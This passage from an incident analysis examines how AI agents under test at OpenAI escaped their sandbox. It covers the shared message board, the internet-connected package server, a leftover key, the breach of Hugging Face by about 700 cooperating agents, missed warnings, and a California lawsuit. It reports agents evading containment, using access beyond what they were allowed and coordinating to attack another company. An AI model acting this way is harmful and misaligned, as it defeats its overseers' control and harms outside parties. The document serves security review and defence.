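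These measures work best in a third environment, separate from training and customer-facing inference. It would have its own accounts and network, and no password or key that works anywhere else. The weights could stay on protected inference servers, which would exchange only commands and results with the sandboxes. The scoring program could run where the agents can't reach it. Engineers could then erase the sandboxes after each test, including any notes or stolen keys left in them.

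### What an earlier review might have caught

Nobody has tested an alternative version of OpenAI's platform, so any claim about what an earlier security review would have prevented is an inference. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident without finding the flaws that agents later used.

A design review would probably have caught the message board. Reviewers would only have had to ask which services all the sandboxes shared and whether an agent could write to them. They would not have needed to know about any secret flaw, because in May the agents used the login they had been given.

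Reviewers would probably not have found the flaws that allowed access to the internet, because several were previously unknown. But they could have noticed that one server was connected to both the internet and untrusted code. If engineers had loaded packages onto it in advance and disconnected it from outside networks, the same flaws would have been much less useful. OpenAI later removed the server, which shows that it was not essential. However, research was already under way, and some jobs had to wait for a replacement.

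The damage on July 19 was partly avoidable. Reviewers could have asked what an intruder in full control of the package server could reach, and then moved the cluster's credentials elsewhere. The agents also used a publicly known flaw in the operating system, which a timely update might have fixed. The key left behind on July 13 was not cleaned up after an intrusion that OpenAI had not yet noticed, so a design review would have helped there only if it had led to temporary servers or better monitoring.

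Staff saw forbidden internet access in May and a network scan in June, but neither led OpenAI to stop the tests. Better architecture would not have fixed this failure to act on warnings. A review could have settled in advance who had authority to stop a test and what evidence would require it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what these agents had done.

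In a lawsuit filed on November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable," alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to order monitoring and secure test environments, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation.

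OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published investigations and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed.

How foreseeable the attack was depends on the date. OpenAI says its original controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, though in 2025 Shah and colleagues had recommended treating models as untrusted insiders. By July 5, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over the package server, so they could reasonably have expected another escape if the tests resumed with the server still connected to the internet. Predicting that 700 agents would cooperate to attack another company would have been much harder,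 but OpenAI could have kept the tests switched off for longer without predicting that.
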